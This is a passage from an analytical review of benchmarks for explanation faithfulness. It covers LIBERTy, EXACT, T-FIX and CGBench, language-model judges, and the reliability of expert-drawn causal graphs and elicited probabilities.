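DeBERTa is about half as sensitive to department as it should be. A faithful explanation of DeBERTa would rank department below gender, seniority and age, while the true causal model ranks it second. Scoring DeBERTa's explanations against the causal graph would therefore penalise the faithful one, even though DeBERTa was trained on data generated from that graph. DeBERTa also predicted the outcome slightly more accurately than Qwen (73.8% against 73.4%), so comparing their accuracy wouldn't have shown which had learned the causes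 better.

The paper concludes that Qwen reflects the causal structure best. In this dataset, its average gap from the true effects across all seven concepts is 0.10, compared with 0.23 for DeBERTa. But for job applicants, DeBERTa is closer, with an average gap of 0.18 compared with Qwen's 0.22.

Toker and colleagues also report that GPT-4o and Llama respond less to race, gender and age, and suggest that their developers trained them to. GPT-4o's results for job applicants support this, since it was less sensitive to demographic details than the trained models were, even though the prompt told it to use them. The interview results are weaker evidence, because GPT-4o was the most sensitive of the five models to race, and Llama hardly responded to anything, including department and length of service.

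### Planted signals and suppressor variables

Tests with images often use a simpler kind of reference answer. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) brings several such tests together on one platform. In one, a model must tell whether a noisy image contains a T-shaped or an L-shaped Tetris block. In another, it must tell round from irregular artificial lesions, which the researchers added to brain scans of healthy adults. The correct explanation consists of the pixels in the blocks or lesions. One score, importance mass accuracy, is the share of an explanation's total credit that falls on those pixels.

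This reference comes from how the researchers made the images, not from the model, so it has the same weakness as an expert graph. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a model may need only some of the correct pixels. Importance mass accuracy allows for this, since an explanation that highlights half of a lesion and nothing else still scores 1.

Suppressor variables are a harder problem. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines them as inputs that are statistically independent of the outcome but improve the prediction in combination with other inputs. Suppose a hospital's lactate analyser reads too high by an amount that varies from day to day, and staff also run a control sample containing no lactate:

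- patient reading = true lactate + error
- control reading = error

The control reading is not informative about the patient by itself, but a good model subtracts it from the patient reading. If the patient reading is 5 and the control reading is 1, the model uses 5 − 1 = 4, and a faithful attribution gives the patient reading 5 and the control reading −1. If we ignore signs, 5/6 of the importance falls on the patient reading, the only one that carries signal, so this attribution has an importance mass accuracy of 0.83. An attribution that leaves out the subtraction gives the control reading 0 and scores 1.

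Background pixels can also act as suppressors, because the model can use them to estimate how bright or noisy an image is. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyzes a two-input problem and finds that most of the methods studied give a suppressor some importance. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) reports that explanation methods have sometimes scored worse on the Tetris images than edge detectors, which mark outlines without using the model.

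Clark and colleagues count it as an error when an explanation gives credit to suppressors, because this can mislead users. A radiologist who sees healthy tissue highlighted may think it is diseased. This is a fair objection to how such explanations are presented, but the model did use that tissue. An edge detector doesn't use the model at all, so its high score comes from the blocks' clear outlines and can't be a sign of faithfulness.

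The disagreement affects which methods researchers develop. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) transforms the weights of a simple approximation of the model around one case to reduce the credit that suppressors get. This method beat the others on the Tetris images. It would suit a radiologist looking for the lesion, but an engineer would want to know about the control reading, because the lactate model will fail if someone forgets to run the control sample.

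Some benchmarks for tabular data also take their answer key from the data. *IMEX* (Massi, 2026) marks each input as connected or unconnected to the target according to the rules that generated three artificial datasets. Some inputs are correlated with one another, so an accurate model could rely on one that the answer key marks as unconnected.

### Clean interventions

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues separate these two kinds of ground truth and use the model's behaviour as theirs. Their reference answer is the fall in the model's output when they remove or lower one component of an artificial input. Removal-based metrics use the same calculation, but here the altered inputs are not out-of-distribution. The images are silhouettes of cartoon birds with parts such as a beak, wings and a tail, and the training data include birds with parts missing. For time series, the researchers trace the bird's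 outline and record its distance from the centre. For tables, they use three inputs with evenly spaced levels and lower one input by a single level.

Nine methods were scored by how much an explanation's distribution of importance overlaps with the reference, where 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.38 for silhouettes, 0.52 for time series and 0.98 for tables. The method that scored 0.98 uses the gradient, or rate of change. This is almost the same quantity as the reference for tables, which is the change in output after a step of one hundredth of the input's range. Integrated Gradients scored only 0.64, but it measures a different quantity because it compares the input with zero.

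Clean interventions don't solve the problem of redundancy, though. If either the beak or the tail alone is enough to identify a bird, the reference gives each an importance of 0.

The benchmarks differ in what they treat as the correct answer:

| Benchmark | How the changed case is made | What an explanation has to match |
|---|---|---|
| CEBaB | A crowdworker edits the text | Change in the model's output |
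| LIBERTy | A causal model sets the concepts and GPT-4o writes the text | Change in the model's output |
| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues | A program removes a part or lowers a value | Change in the model's output |
| EXACT | No changed case | Location of the planted signal |
| IMEX | No changed case | Inputs that the data rules connect to the target |

Only LIBERTy's reference includes effects that pass from one concept to another. None of the five examines the model's internals, which researchers can do when they plant a known mechanism there.

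### What realism is lost

LIBERTy's texts are about 300 to 350 words long, and GPT-4o had instructions to mention every concept explicitly. In one published statement, a marketing specialist tells a prospective employer about coming from "a low socioeconomic background", which few real applicants would write. Real texts leave readers to infer most such facts, which makes a concept harder to identify and to change cleanly. Even with these instructions, annotators could find only 84.7% of the intended values in the job applications, compared with 100% in the forum posts.

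LIBERTy's list of concepts is also complete, in that nothing else affects the text except the persona and the template. A real patient's notes also depend on the hospital, the doctor's habits and undiagnosed illnesses. If one of these factors affects both a listed concept and the rest of the note, matching may attribute that factor's effect to the concept.

Toker and colleagues reply that language models write a growing share of real text, so synthetic inputs are becoming normal. That is true of the text's style, but a model drafting a real clinical note doesn't start from eight known values and a recorded noise term. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues more cautiously say that synthetic tests should complement evaluation in real applications, not replace it. The reversal between CEBaB and LIBERTy supports their caution, because a hospital would have picked a different explanation method depending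 on which benchmark it consulted.

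## What do benchmarks built on experts' own criteria find?

For several benchmarks, specialists described what they look for when they make the same judgement as the model. The benchmarks measure expert alignment, meaning whether an explanation mentions or highlights those things. Most use real data, such as X-rays, patient records and scientific papers. Nobody knows the equations behind a real hospital record, so evaluators cannot compute counterfactuals for it as LIBERTy does for its generated texts.

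### Regions that radiologists mark

The simplest way for an expert to specify a right answer is to outline part of an image. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues tested seven methods of producing heat maps, which highlight the parts of an X-ray that influenced a model's output. The test covered ten common conditions, and a good heat map had to show where the disease was. Grad-CAM, one of the seven, fell furthest behind the human benchmark on small findings with complicated shapes. It did better when the model was more confident, so some poor heat maps may have accurately reflected a model that had not found the disease.

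Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* suggests that heat maps could help physicians notice when a model focuses on an irrelevant spot. A heat map that revealed such a mistake would lose points on this benchmark, because the irrelevant spot lies outside the diseased area.

Experts also differ over where to look and what to outline. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) used 91 chest X-rays. One radiologist's gaze had a similarity of 0.63 to that of the others, while Grad-CAM's heat maps scored between 0.19 and 0.44 against the radiologists' gaze. But much of the agreement came from everyone looking at the middle of the image. After a correction for this, each radiologist's gaze was only slightly more similar to the average of the others than to the general preference for the centre.

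Outlines of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, are a particular problem. *CheXseg* (2021) reports that a trained model's outlines scored 156% higher than radiologists' outlines on overlap with the reference. The highest possible score is 1, so the radiologists scored at most 0.39. Perhaps the model had learned the habits of whoever drew the reference outlines. Agreement on whether atelectasis is present can also be low. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In one set of labels in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026), annotators had a kappa of 0.15 for atelectasis and 0.67 for fluid around the lungs.

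### Scoring the vocabulary of an explanation

Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, asked whether a method divides an input into groups that mean something to an expert, such as organs in a photograph from gallbladder surgery. If experts have marked the right regions, the score for one group is its overlap with the best-matching region:

group score = pixels in both / pixels in either

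Each pixel then gets the average score of the groups that contain it, and the FIXScore is the average over all pixels. When there are no marked regions, an expert-approved formula scores the groups. For maps of matter in the universe, for example, a group scores well if it contains only dense clusters or only empty regions.

The baseline results show a weakness in the measure. On the surgical images, treating the entire picture as one group scored 0.46, higher than any of the eight real or random ways of dividing it. That score equals the fraction of the picture that the largest marked organ covers, so it is high when one organ fills much of the view. On politeness, random groups of words scored 0.65 and the best method scored 0.69. For chest X-rays, a pre-trained model produced the reference outlines of the lungs, heart and other structures, because the researchers could find no dataset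 with both outlines and diagnoses.

FIX doesn't determine which groups of features affected the output, so it tests only whether an explanation could be put in terms that experts use. Its successor, T-FIX, scores the explanations themselves.

### The seven tasks of T-FIX

Havaldar and colleagues posted T-FIX in November 2025 and later revised it. Each task has about 100 examples, and a language model must give an answer and a written explanation for each.

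| Task | Input | Expert | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate two properties of the universe | Simulated map of matter | Astronomer | 6 |
| Classify an astronomical object | Brightness over time | Astrophysicist | 7 |
| Rate politeness | Message in one of four languages | Psychologist | 19 |
| Identify an emotion | Reddit comment | Psychologist | 18 |
| Find safe and unsafe places to cut | Image from gallbladder surgery | Surgeon | 9 |
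| Predict cardiac arrest within 5 minutes | Two minutes of heart tracing | Cardiologist | 10 |
| Predict sepsis within 12 hours | Two hours of emergency records | Lung physician | 9 |

The criteria are the things an expert would consider. OpenAI's o3 model searched the literature and drafted each list of criteria with citations. Over at least two rounds, an expert then removed mistakes, added what was missing and checked that colleagues would accept the result.

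The criteria for sepsis are an age of at least 65, a positive result on the SIRS clinical checklist, high scores on three other checklists (qSOFA, NEWS and SOFA), raised lactate, low blood pressure, a high shock index (heart rate divided by blood pressure), and an early order for antibiotics or blood cultures.

### One explanation, four stages

Suppose a model writes: "This patient is at high risk of sepsis. She is 72, her temperature is 38.9°C and her heart rate is 112. Her blood glucose is raised, and she may have an untreated urinary infection." A second language model, the judge, scores this in four stages:

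1. Extraction. The judge splits the text into six claims: high risk, age, temperature, heart rate, glucose and infection.
2. Filtering. It removes claims that the record does not support or that do not help to explain the prediction. The urinary infection is speculation, and "high risk" only repeats the prediction, so both go.
3. Grouping. It assigns the remaining claims to criteria. Age goes under the age criterion, and temperature and heart rate go under SIRS. Heart rate also goes under the shock index. Glucose fits nothing.
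4. Alignment. It labels each group complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0). Age is complete. So is SIRS, which needs two abnormal signs. The shock index is partial, because the explanation gives no blood pressure.

A claim that belongs to several groups takes the highest of their labels, so heart rate gets 1. With n for the number of extracted claims, the score is:

expert alignment = (1/n) × Σ (highest label of any group containing claim i)

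Filtered claims count as zeros in the average, so the result here is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 6 = 0.5.

FIX would have averaged the labels and given heart rate 0.75. Havaldar and colleagues prefer the maximum because a claim that fully meets one criterion should not score lower for also touching on another. They prove that the maximum is the only rule that satisfies this and a few similar conditions, provided the order of the labels makes no difference.

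The first version of T-FIX had no grouping stage. It would have assessed temperature and heart rate separately, rated each as partial because neither establishes SIRS alone, and given the explanation a score of 0.33. The experts objected that clinicians consider such signs together, so the researchers redesigned the pipeline.

Like precision, the score falls when an explanation includes irrelevant claims but not when it omits relevant ones. If the model left out the glucose, its score would rise to 3/5 = 0.6, even if glucose had influenced the prediction. "The patient is at risk because she is 72" would score 1. Havaldar and colleagues measure how widely models draw on the criteria, but only across a whole dataset, because they think most good explanations need only three to five criteria. That is sensible for a single patient, but it lets very short explanations score highly.

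### High scores and poor answers

The revised version tested six models in January 2026, all since superseded. Scores were high in cosmology and psychology but low for sepsis. With a plain prompt and GPT-5-mini as judge, the models scored 0.74 to 0.90 on maps of matter, 0.87 to 0.92 on emotion and 0.54 to 0.76 on gallbladder surgery.

The first version tested four older models and gave ranges of 0.22 to 0.62, 0.40 to 0.56 and 0.21 to 0.39 on the same three tasks. Comparing the two versions doesn't show whether explanations improved, because the scoring method and the judge changed along with the models, and no model was tested in both.

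The results for gallbladder surgery show that the scores can be only weakly related to whether the model's answer is correct. The second column gives the overlap between the regions the model chose and those surgeons marked. The other columns give the expert-alignment scores from three judges.

| Model | Overlap with surgeons | Judge: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Judge: GPT-5-mini | Judge: Qwen2.5-VL |
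|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Pro | 0.014 | 0.681 | 0.538 | **0.686** |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.149 | **0.777** | **0.757** | 0.643 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.273 | 0.665 | 0.753 | 0.666 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | **0.290** | 0.625 | 0.677 | 0.594 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.216 | 0.666 | 0.697 | 0.617 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.201 | 0.660 | 0.685 | 0.594 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the best regions, but every judge rated its explanations last or near last. Qwen rated GPT-5.2-Pro's explanations highest, although the regions that model chose had almost no overlap with the surgeons'. The overlap rose to 0.162 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the low figure was partly due to the prompt.

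Havaldar and colleagues also correlated the alignment score with accuracy across the 100 examples in each task. They found mostly insignificant correlations and concluded that the two are largely independent. Their test had an 86% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30 but only a 52% chance of detecting one of 0.20, so they could have missed a modest correlation.

The models' poor performance is another reason for caution. With the plain prompt, they got 59% to 65% of the sepsis cases right, where guessing would get about 50%. They correctly classified 4% to 24% of the astronomical objects, choosing among 14 classes. If most correct answers are lucky guesses, even excellent criteria could not separate them from the wrong ones.

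The cardiac arrest labels cause a different problem. A patient is labeled "yes" if at least three vital signs, such as breathing rate and blood oxygen, go outside set limits within two minutes. This is a serious deterioration but not cardiac arrest, which is what the cardiologist's ten criteria are about. A model could therefore reason exactly as the cardiologist recommends and still be marked wrong.

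### Can a language model be the judge?

Havaldar and colleagues describe the pipeline as robust to the choice of judge because different judges rank the models largely consistently. The results for the maps of matter partly support this. All three judges put the two Claude models last, but the Gemini judge put a Gemini model first and the GPT judge put a GPT model first. Some judges also give higher scores than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.45 with one judge and 0.74 with another, so scores from different judges are not comparable.

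The claim does not hold for gallbladder surgery. GPT-5.2-Pro ranked second under the Gemini judge, last under GPT-5-mini and first under Qwen. The rank correlation between the GPT-5-mini and Qwen judges is 0.06.

The researchers also checked the judge by hand on 35 explanations. Six annotators, working in pairs, rated it 94% accurate for extraction, 87% for filtering and 92% for alignment. They agreed with each other more on extraction, with a kappa of 0.72, than on the other two stages, where it was about 0.40. By task, agreement was lowest for sepsis, at 0.35. The annotators were PhD students in machine learning who had co-written the paper, though experts had taught them how to judge explanations in the experts' fields. The paper's revised version has a new judge and a new grouping stage but gives the same accuracy and kappa figures as the first version, to three decimal places, so the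 figures probably describe the older pipeline.

Each expert also reviewed 10 to 20 claims from their own field and largely agreed with the judge. But the judge treated "we" as a sign of solidarity when the word referred to an institution, and the surgeon found explanations that described tissue not present in the image.

### Are the criteria independent expert knowledge?

A language model drafted the criteria, other language models wrote the explanations, and another compared the two. All of them probably learned from much the same textbooks and papers. An explanation may therefore match the criteria because both repeat what is commonly written about sepsis.

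The experts modified, removed and replaced criteria, but they worked from the model's draft, and people given a plausible list may not notice what it lacks. Asking experts to write their own lists before seeing the draft would show how much it influenced them. In the first version, only one expert checked each list, which Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They used the literature search partly to avoid relying too much on one person's views.

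For sepsis, the origin of the draft matters less, because SIRS, qSOFA, NEWS and SOFA are published clinical tools that o3 only had to find. The experts also made some substantive corrections. The cardiologist complained that one definition treated a 30-year-old as of "advanced age", and the final list puts the threshold at 65. These criteria are best described as textbook knowledge that an expert has approved, and they are weak evidence of what experts would have said unprompted.

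### Explanations written by gene curators

*CGBENCH* (Queen, Zhang and Zou, 2025) uses explanations that specialists had already written for their work. ClinGen, a resource funded by the US National Institutes of Health, brings together panels of experts who read genetics papers and decide whether a gene or a variant of it causes a disease. They record a code for each piece of evidence about a variant. The code BS3, for example, means that well-established experiments showed no damage to the protein's function, which is strong evidence that the variant is benign. The benchmark includes 2,680 of these experts' explanations.

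In the main task, a language model reads a paper, chooses a code and explains the choice. The best of eight models, o4-mini, had a precision of 0.42 on the full code without worked examples. For cases in which the model had chosen a correct code, Queen and colleagues asked a judge whether the model's explanation and the curator's referred to the same evidence and drew the same conclusion. They ran the judge 20 times, varying the order of the two explanations, and took the majority verdict.

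| Model | Agreement without examples | Agreement with 30 examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49% | 70% |
| Llama 4 | 53% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 66% | 68% |

Even when these models chose the right code, the judge often found that their reason differed from the curator's. The large improvement for GPT-4o may be partly stylistic. Queen and colleagues suggest that the examples show the model how curators write, which could lead the judge to rate its explanations as more similar to the curators'.

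A medical trainee helped review 40 outputs to calibrate the judge. The judge recognised every true match but rejected only 45% of the pairs that did not match. It did worse when given the full paper, perhaps because it began to assess whether the explanations were correct instead of whether they matched.

With these error rates, the judge would report 55% agreement even if no explanation matched. It would report 70% if only about 34% matched, since 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.55 ≈ 0.70. GPT-4o's 49% without examples is below this 55% minimum, so the error rates, which were measured on 40 outputs, evidently do not apply to the whole benchmark. The percentages are therefore too uncertain to show how often the models reason as curators do.

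Queen and colleagues also point out that a model may give a valid reason that the curator did not mention, so they take agreement with the curator to mean that an explanation matches a human interpretation, not that it is correct. CGBench has a better reference than T-FIX, because specialists wrote it for a particular paper and a real decision, but its judge has been shown to be unreliable.

### How causal are the criteria?

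Of the nine sepsis criteria, only age comes before the disease. Seven are signs of illness, and the ninth, an early order for antibiotics or blood cultures, is the doctors' response to a suspected infection. Such an order is good evidence of sepsis but does not cause it.

Scoring the same explanation against an expert graph and against a list of criteria can therefore give opposite results. In the first section's causal graph, lactate is a consequence of organ dysfunction and no arrow runs from lactate to organ dysfunction, so an explanation that named only lactate as a cause of organ dysfunction would have a precision of 0. In T-FIX, a claim that a patient's raised lactate points to sepsis can earn full marks.

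Some of the criteria also restate how the researchers labelled the patients. They labelled a patient high-risk if the patient had a fever, a SOFA score showing organ dysfunction, and either a blood culture or at least two hours of antibiotics. Fever is part of SIRS, and the other items appear in the criteria almost unchanged, so an explanation that cites them comes close to repeating the definition of the correct label.

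The sepsis expert objected to models citing risk factors, on the grounds that these raise the likelihood of sepsis without causing it and are not diagnostic criteria. Yet the list of criteria itself begins with age, a risk factor. In a causal graph, a variable counts as a cause if intervening on it changes the probability of the disease, so an epidemiologist might well draw an arrow from a risk factor to sepsis that this physician would reject.

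The cosmology criteria run from effect to cause. One states that a high count of dense clusters implies a higher σ₈, a measure of how unevenly matter is spread, but in the simulations behind the maps, σ₈ is a setting that shapes the clusters. The surgical criteria are mostly rules of conduct, such as never dividing a vessel before identifying it. The politeness criteria come closest to a list of causes, because adding "thank you" to a message plausibly makes readers rate it as more polite.

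The curators' evidence in CGBench is much more causal. It includes rescue experiments, in which researchers try to reverse the effects of a faulty gene. These are interventions in the causal-graph sense, but they concern the causes of a disease, so they don't show what caused the language model to choose its answer.

In one check, Queen and colleagues replaced the text of each paper with its catalogue number and asked the models for a code as before. The precision of o4-mini in judging whether the evidence pointed towards harm or harmlessness was 0.88 with the catalogue number, compared with 0.74 with the paper. It was still 0.85 with the catalogue number of a random paper, probably because the model had already learned about many of the variants. But its precision for the full code fell from 0.42 with the paper to 0.24 without it.

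A model given the paper can therefore cite the same experiment as the curator even if it would have called the variant harmful without reading about it. T-FIX has the same limitation because the judge compares the explanation with the record and the criteria, and nobody reruns the model on an altered record.

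## How reliable are experts' causal beliefs?

An expert graph or checklist used as a reference answer is only as accurate as the beliefs behind it. Those beliefs are hard to test, because researchers mostly consult experts on questions that no experiment has settled. The evidence on their accuracy comes from small textbook graphs, comparisons of experts with one another and with data, and trials of treatments that doctors already believed in.

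### Tests on textbook graphs

Asia is a causal graph about lung disease, used as a teaching example, with eight variables and eight arrows. A visit to Asia can lead to tuberculosis, smoking can cause lung cancer and bronchitis, and these illnesses can cause breathlessness. Tuberculosis and cancer also show up on an X-ray. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Learning Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, recruited 20 people online as "expert informants" and asked them about pairs of these variables without showing them the graph. In one form of the survey, participants said whether one variable directly influences the other. In another, they rated from −10 to 10 how strongly they believed that one variable influences the other, either directly or through other variables.

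Some participants gave ratings near the ends of the scale for most pairs, while others' ratings varied from pair to pair. Participants broadly agreed on some pairs and disagreed on others. Lin and colleagues report this spread, but not how many answers matched the graph or what qualifications the participants had. The survey is therefore evidence that people differ, but we can't use it to estimate how often a lung specialist would be right.

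*Causal Order* (Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues, 2023) counted the errors made by 15 annotators who had undergraduate-level training in science or engineering and no formal experience with causality. Three annotators worked on each graph, using either a pairwise or a triplet method. In the pairwise method, they judged whether one variable in each pair causes the other. In the triplet method, they drew arrows among three variables at a time, and a majority vote over all the triplets containing a pair decided how those two variables were related. The researchers used the correct answer to break ties, which makes the triplet results look better.

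The table gives the average structural Hamming distance, which is the number of missing, added and reversed arrows. The "perfect expert" column comes from applying a formula in the same paper to each graph. It shows how many errors someone who knew every cause and effect would make if asked only about pairs of variables.

| Graph | True arrows | Perfect expert, pairs | Annotators, pairs | Annotators, triplets |
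|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer (5 variables) | 4 | 4 | 4.33 | 3.67 |
| Earthquake (5 variables) | 4 | 4 | 4.67 | 1.67 |
| Survey (6 variables) | 6 | 7 | 6.33 | 3.67 |
| Modified Asia (7 variables) | 8 | 4 | 11.67 | 11.33 |

Modified Asia leaves out an artificial variable, "tuberculosis or cancer". The figures for it are based on the assumption that, without this variable, each disease points directly to its symptoms.

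On all four graphs, the graph built from the pairwise answers was further from the truth than a graph with no arrows. This is partly because the measure can favour empty graphs. On the first three graphs, the annotators also did about as well as a perfect expert would have done with the same questions, so they may have known the causes fairly well and given answers that were true but unsuitable for drawing a graph.

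On Modified Asia, by contrast, the annotators made almost 12 errors on 21 pairs, nearly three times as many as the perfect expert. This graph requires the most medical knowledge, so doctors might have done much better, but the study didn't include any.

Even here, "correct" means agreeing with a graph that other people drew. Vashishtha and colleagues note that human experts constructed all of their reference graphs. Experts also constructed the Sachs network of proteins, a standard test in research on learning causal graphs from data.

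### Direct and indirect causes

The perfect expert's answers can lead to mistakes because a question about two variables leaves out any variables between them. In the Cancer graph, pollution and smoking cause cancer, and cancer causes breathlessness and a positive X-ray. Asked whether smoking causes breathlessness, the expert correctly says yes. An evaluator who turns every "yes" into an arrow will draw an arrow from smoking to breathlessness, although the true graph connects them only through cancer. The same happens for smoking and X-ray, pollution and breathlessness, and pollution and X-ray, which makes four false arrows.

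In general, the number of false arrows is:

false arrows = Σ (descendants of each variable − children of each variable)

A variable's descendants are all the variables it affects, directly or indirectly, and its children are the ones it affects directly. Smoking has three descendants and one child, so it contributes two false arrows. Pollution contributes another two, and the other variables contribute none.

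Vashishtha and colleagues therefore recommend asking experts only for a causal order, meaning which variables come before which others. They count an error for each true arrow that runs against the order. For the Cancer and Earthquake graphs, the annotators made no such errors in either version. For modified Asia, an average of 1.33 of the eight arrows ran against the order in the triplet version, compared with 11.33 errors in the graph. The annotators usually knew which of two variables came first, even when they were wrong about the arrows.

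The answers may also fail to give an order. In the pairwise version of modified Asia, they contained an average of three loops, in which A causes B, B causes C and C causes A, so the variables in a loop can't be ordered. The triplet version produced no loops, so asking a better question can avoid some apparent ignorance.

An order is a weak reference answer, though. It rules out the claim that a later variable caused an earlier one, such as lactate causing organ dysfunction, but not the claim that dryness of the mouth raises a patient's risk, provided dryness comes earlier in the order. Vashishtha and colleagues simulated graphs with six variables and found that graphs with a correct order could still have from 0 to 14 wrong arrows.

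For scoring explanations, it is more useful to ask experts whether changing one variable would change another, either directly or through other variables. The answer doesn't depend on which other variables are on the list, so the expert doesn't have to keep the whole graph in mind. The evaluator can use the answers to identify which variables affect the outcome, but not to mark an explanation wrong about direct effects. Judging those would require the expert to consider all the possible intermediate variables.

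### Direction and size

The order of events often determines the direction of a causal arrow. Ellison and Rhoma (2025), in *Directed acyclic graphs as conceptual and analytical tools*, point out that even when knowledge of a relationship is uncertain or contested, a later event cannot have caused an earlier one. For example, people without medical training know that an infection can't change a patient's age. The direction is harder to determine when two things develop together. Malnutrition and infection, for example, can each make the other worse, and a graph without loops can represent this only by giving each a separate variable for each point in time.

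Experts find the size of an effect much harder to judge. *Experiences with Eliciting Probabilities from Multiple Experts* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2012) compared veterinary experts' estimates for a system that detects classical swine fever, a viral disease of pigs. The system had 32 variables, and a single Dutch expert had supplied all of its more than 1,100 probabilities. At meetings in six other European countries, the researchers asked 38 experts for some of the same probabilities. Each question described a pig in words, and the expert marked a point on a scale from 0 to 100 that also had verbal labels such as "probable".

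| Probability of the sign | Dutch expert | Range of the others | Average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tear marks, in early swine fever with no other infection | 0.29 | 0.15 to 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Snivelling, with an infection of the upper airways | 0.20 | 0.26 to 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Snivelling, without such an infection | 0.01 | 0.05 to 0.96 | 0.30 |

Every other expert gave a higher number than the one in the system for both snivelling questions. An airway infection raises the probability of snivelling by 0.19 according to the Dutch figures, but by 0.44 according to the averages of the other experts' answers. If an evaluator used these numbers as reference effects, the same explanation could have a small or large error depending on which vet the evaluator consulted.

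The experts agreed much more about the order of the probabilities. Of the 29 who answered both snivelling questions, 28 (97%) considered snivelling at least as likely with an airway infection as without one. The researchers also expected a particular order for four probabilities of tear marks, each given different other infections in the pig. Eighteen of 29 experts (62%) gave numbers in that order. Someone who picked four different numbers at random would do so about 4% of the time, so 62% is a good result, but more than a third of the experts still had at least one comparison the wrong way round.

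Some of the disagreement seems to have come from how the estimates were collected. In one country, the average estimate for tear marks was only 0.21. The experts there said that swine fever didn't exist in their country. A recording of the meeting also suggested that some of them may have estimated the probability that the sign would be absent, because a moderator had translated the questions on the spot. The researchers also suspect that a remark made aloud in a meeting could pull everyone's estimates together, in which case close agreement within a country would not be evidence of accuracy.

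These comparisons measure only how much the experts agree, because nobody counted the snivelling pigs to check the estimates. Still, at most one of two conflicting numbers can be right, so a wide range of estimates limits how accurate the experts can be as a group. Agreement on the order doesn't show that the experts are right, because they could all share the same mistake.

### Whether an arrow exists

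An arrow in a causal graph means only that some direct effect exists. A missing arrow, as Ellison and Rhoma point out, means the direct effect is exactly zero, so experts who aren't sure about a link make a stronger claim by leaving it out than by drawing it.

An expert may also leave out an arrow without meaning to deny a causal link. Lin and colleagues imagine a lung specialist who knows all about smoking but nothing about the risks of travel, and who leaves the link between travel to Asia and tuberculosis unspecified. In the finished graph, the missing arrow looks the same as a judgement that travel has no effect. An explanation that correctly mentioned travel would then lose points, even though the specialist never judged whether it has an effect. Recording "no effect" and "don't know" separately would let the evaluator exclude the "don't know" pairs from the score.

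Data can suggest which links the experts have missed. *Constructing Causal Life-Course Models* (2023) compared models built by two subject experts with models learned by an algorithm from records of a group of Danish men between 1953 and 2017. The algorithm looks for links that remain after accounting for other variables, and uses the time order of the records to decide which way the links can run. It found only some of the experts' links, but was especially good at finding the direct links in which the experts had expressed high confidence.

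That is modest evidence that experts' confidence is informative. Lin and colleagues warn that confidence and accuracy need not go together. Strong effects are also easier for both experts and algorithms to detect, so the match may show only that the experts were surest of the largest effects. An evaluator could still give more weight to the arrows that experts are sure about.

The algorithm also proposed links that weren't in the experts' models, and most of them seemed plausible in a later assessment. The study suggests that the experts may have overlooked real causes. If so, an explanation could have lost points for naming them. But once a link has been suggested, people can often think of a mechanism for it, even if the link is false. A fairer check would have experts judge the algorithm's links mixed with random ones, without knowing which were which. If the random links also seemed plausible,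 the later assessment would be weak evidence that the experts had missed real causes.

### How researchers make expert graphs in practice

Published causal graphs are the most obvious source of ready-made reference answers. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* (Tennant, Murray and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 234 health research articles from 1999 to 2017 that reported using causal graphs. Only 144 (62%) made a graph available. These graphs had a median of 12 variables and 29 arrows, and included a median of 46% of the arrows possible without loops. Eight of the 144 articles (6%) cited a source for at least one arrow, and none of the 234 reported checking whether the graph was compatible with the data.

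Recent work in leading journals gives more support for its arrows, but not much more. Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, examined 72 graphs from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*:

| What the article reported | Graphs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published evidence for the arrows, with citations | 11 | 15% |
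| Evidence for the arrows, without citations | 11 | 15% |
| No stated basis for the arrows | 50 | 70% |
| Involvement of expert knowledge | 11 | 15% |
| That the graph dated from the design stage of the study | 26 | 36% |

Experts may have drawn some of the other 61 graphs too, since medical researchers are often experts in their own subject and may not think to say so. But a reader can't tell whether an arrow is based on a trial, long clinical experience or a guess. In 39 of the 72 cases (54%), the researchers also adjusted for different variables from those their own graphs implied, sometimes because the data were missing.

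Another reason to be careful about reusing these graphs is that epidemiologists draw them to decide which variables to adjust for. For that purpose, leaving out a common cause does more damage than adding an unnecessary arrow, so a cautious researcher will include doubtful arrows. If some of those arrows are wrong, an evaluator who scores explanations against the graph won't penalize an explanation for making the same false causal claims.

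The density of the graphs makes this worse. In a graph with 12 variables, the outcome last in the order, and 46% of the possible arrows placed at random, an average of about nine of the other 11 variables have some route to the outcome. A score that penalises explanations for crediting variables that have no effect would then apply to only about two variables, even though crediting such variables is one of the few errors that arrows without numbers can reveal.

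A study of chronic back pain shows a more careful way to build a graph. *Chronic low back pain causal risk factors identified by Mendelian randomization* began with arrows between all the variables, and two of its authors then graded the evidence for each relationship:

1. expert opinion only, from published causal models;
2. an association at a single point in time;
3. evidence that the supposed cause came first;
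4. an analysis that controlled for confounders;
5. a study design that controls for confounders, such as a comparison of twins.

They kept every arrow with evidence at level 4 or 5 and used their own judgement about the rest. The final graph therefore still depends partly on opinion, but the grades show which arrows do. An evaluator with such a graph could report separate scores for the well-supported arrows and those based on opinion.

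### When trials test what doctors believe

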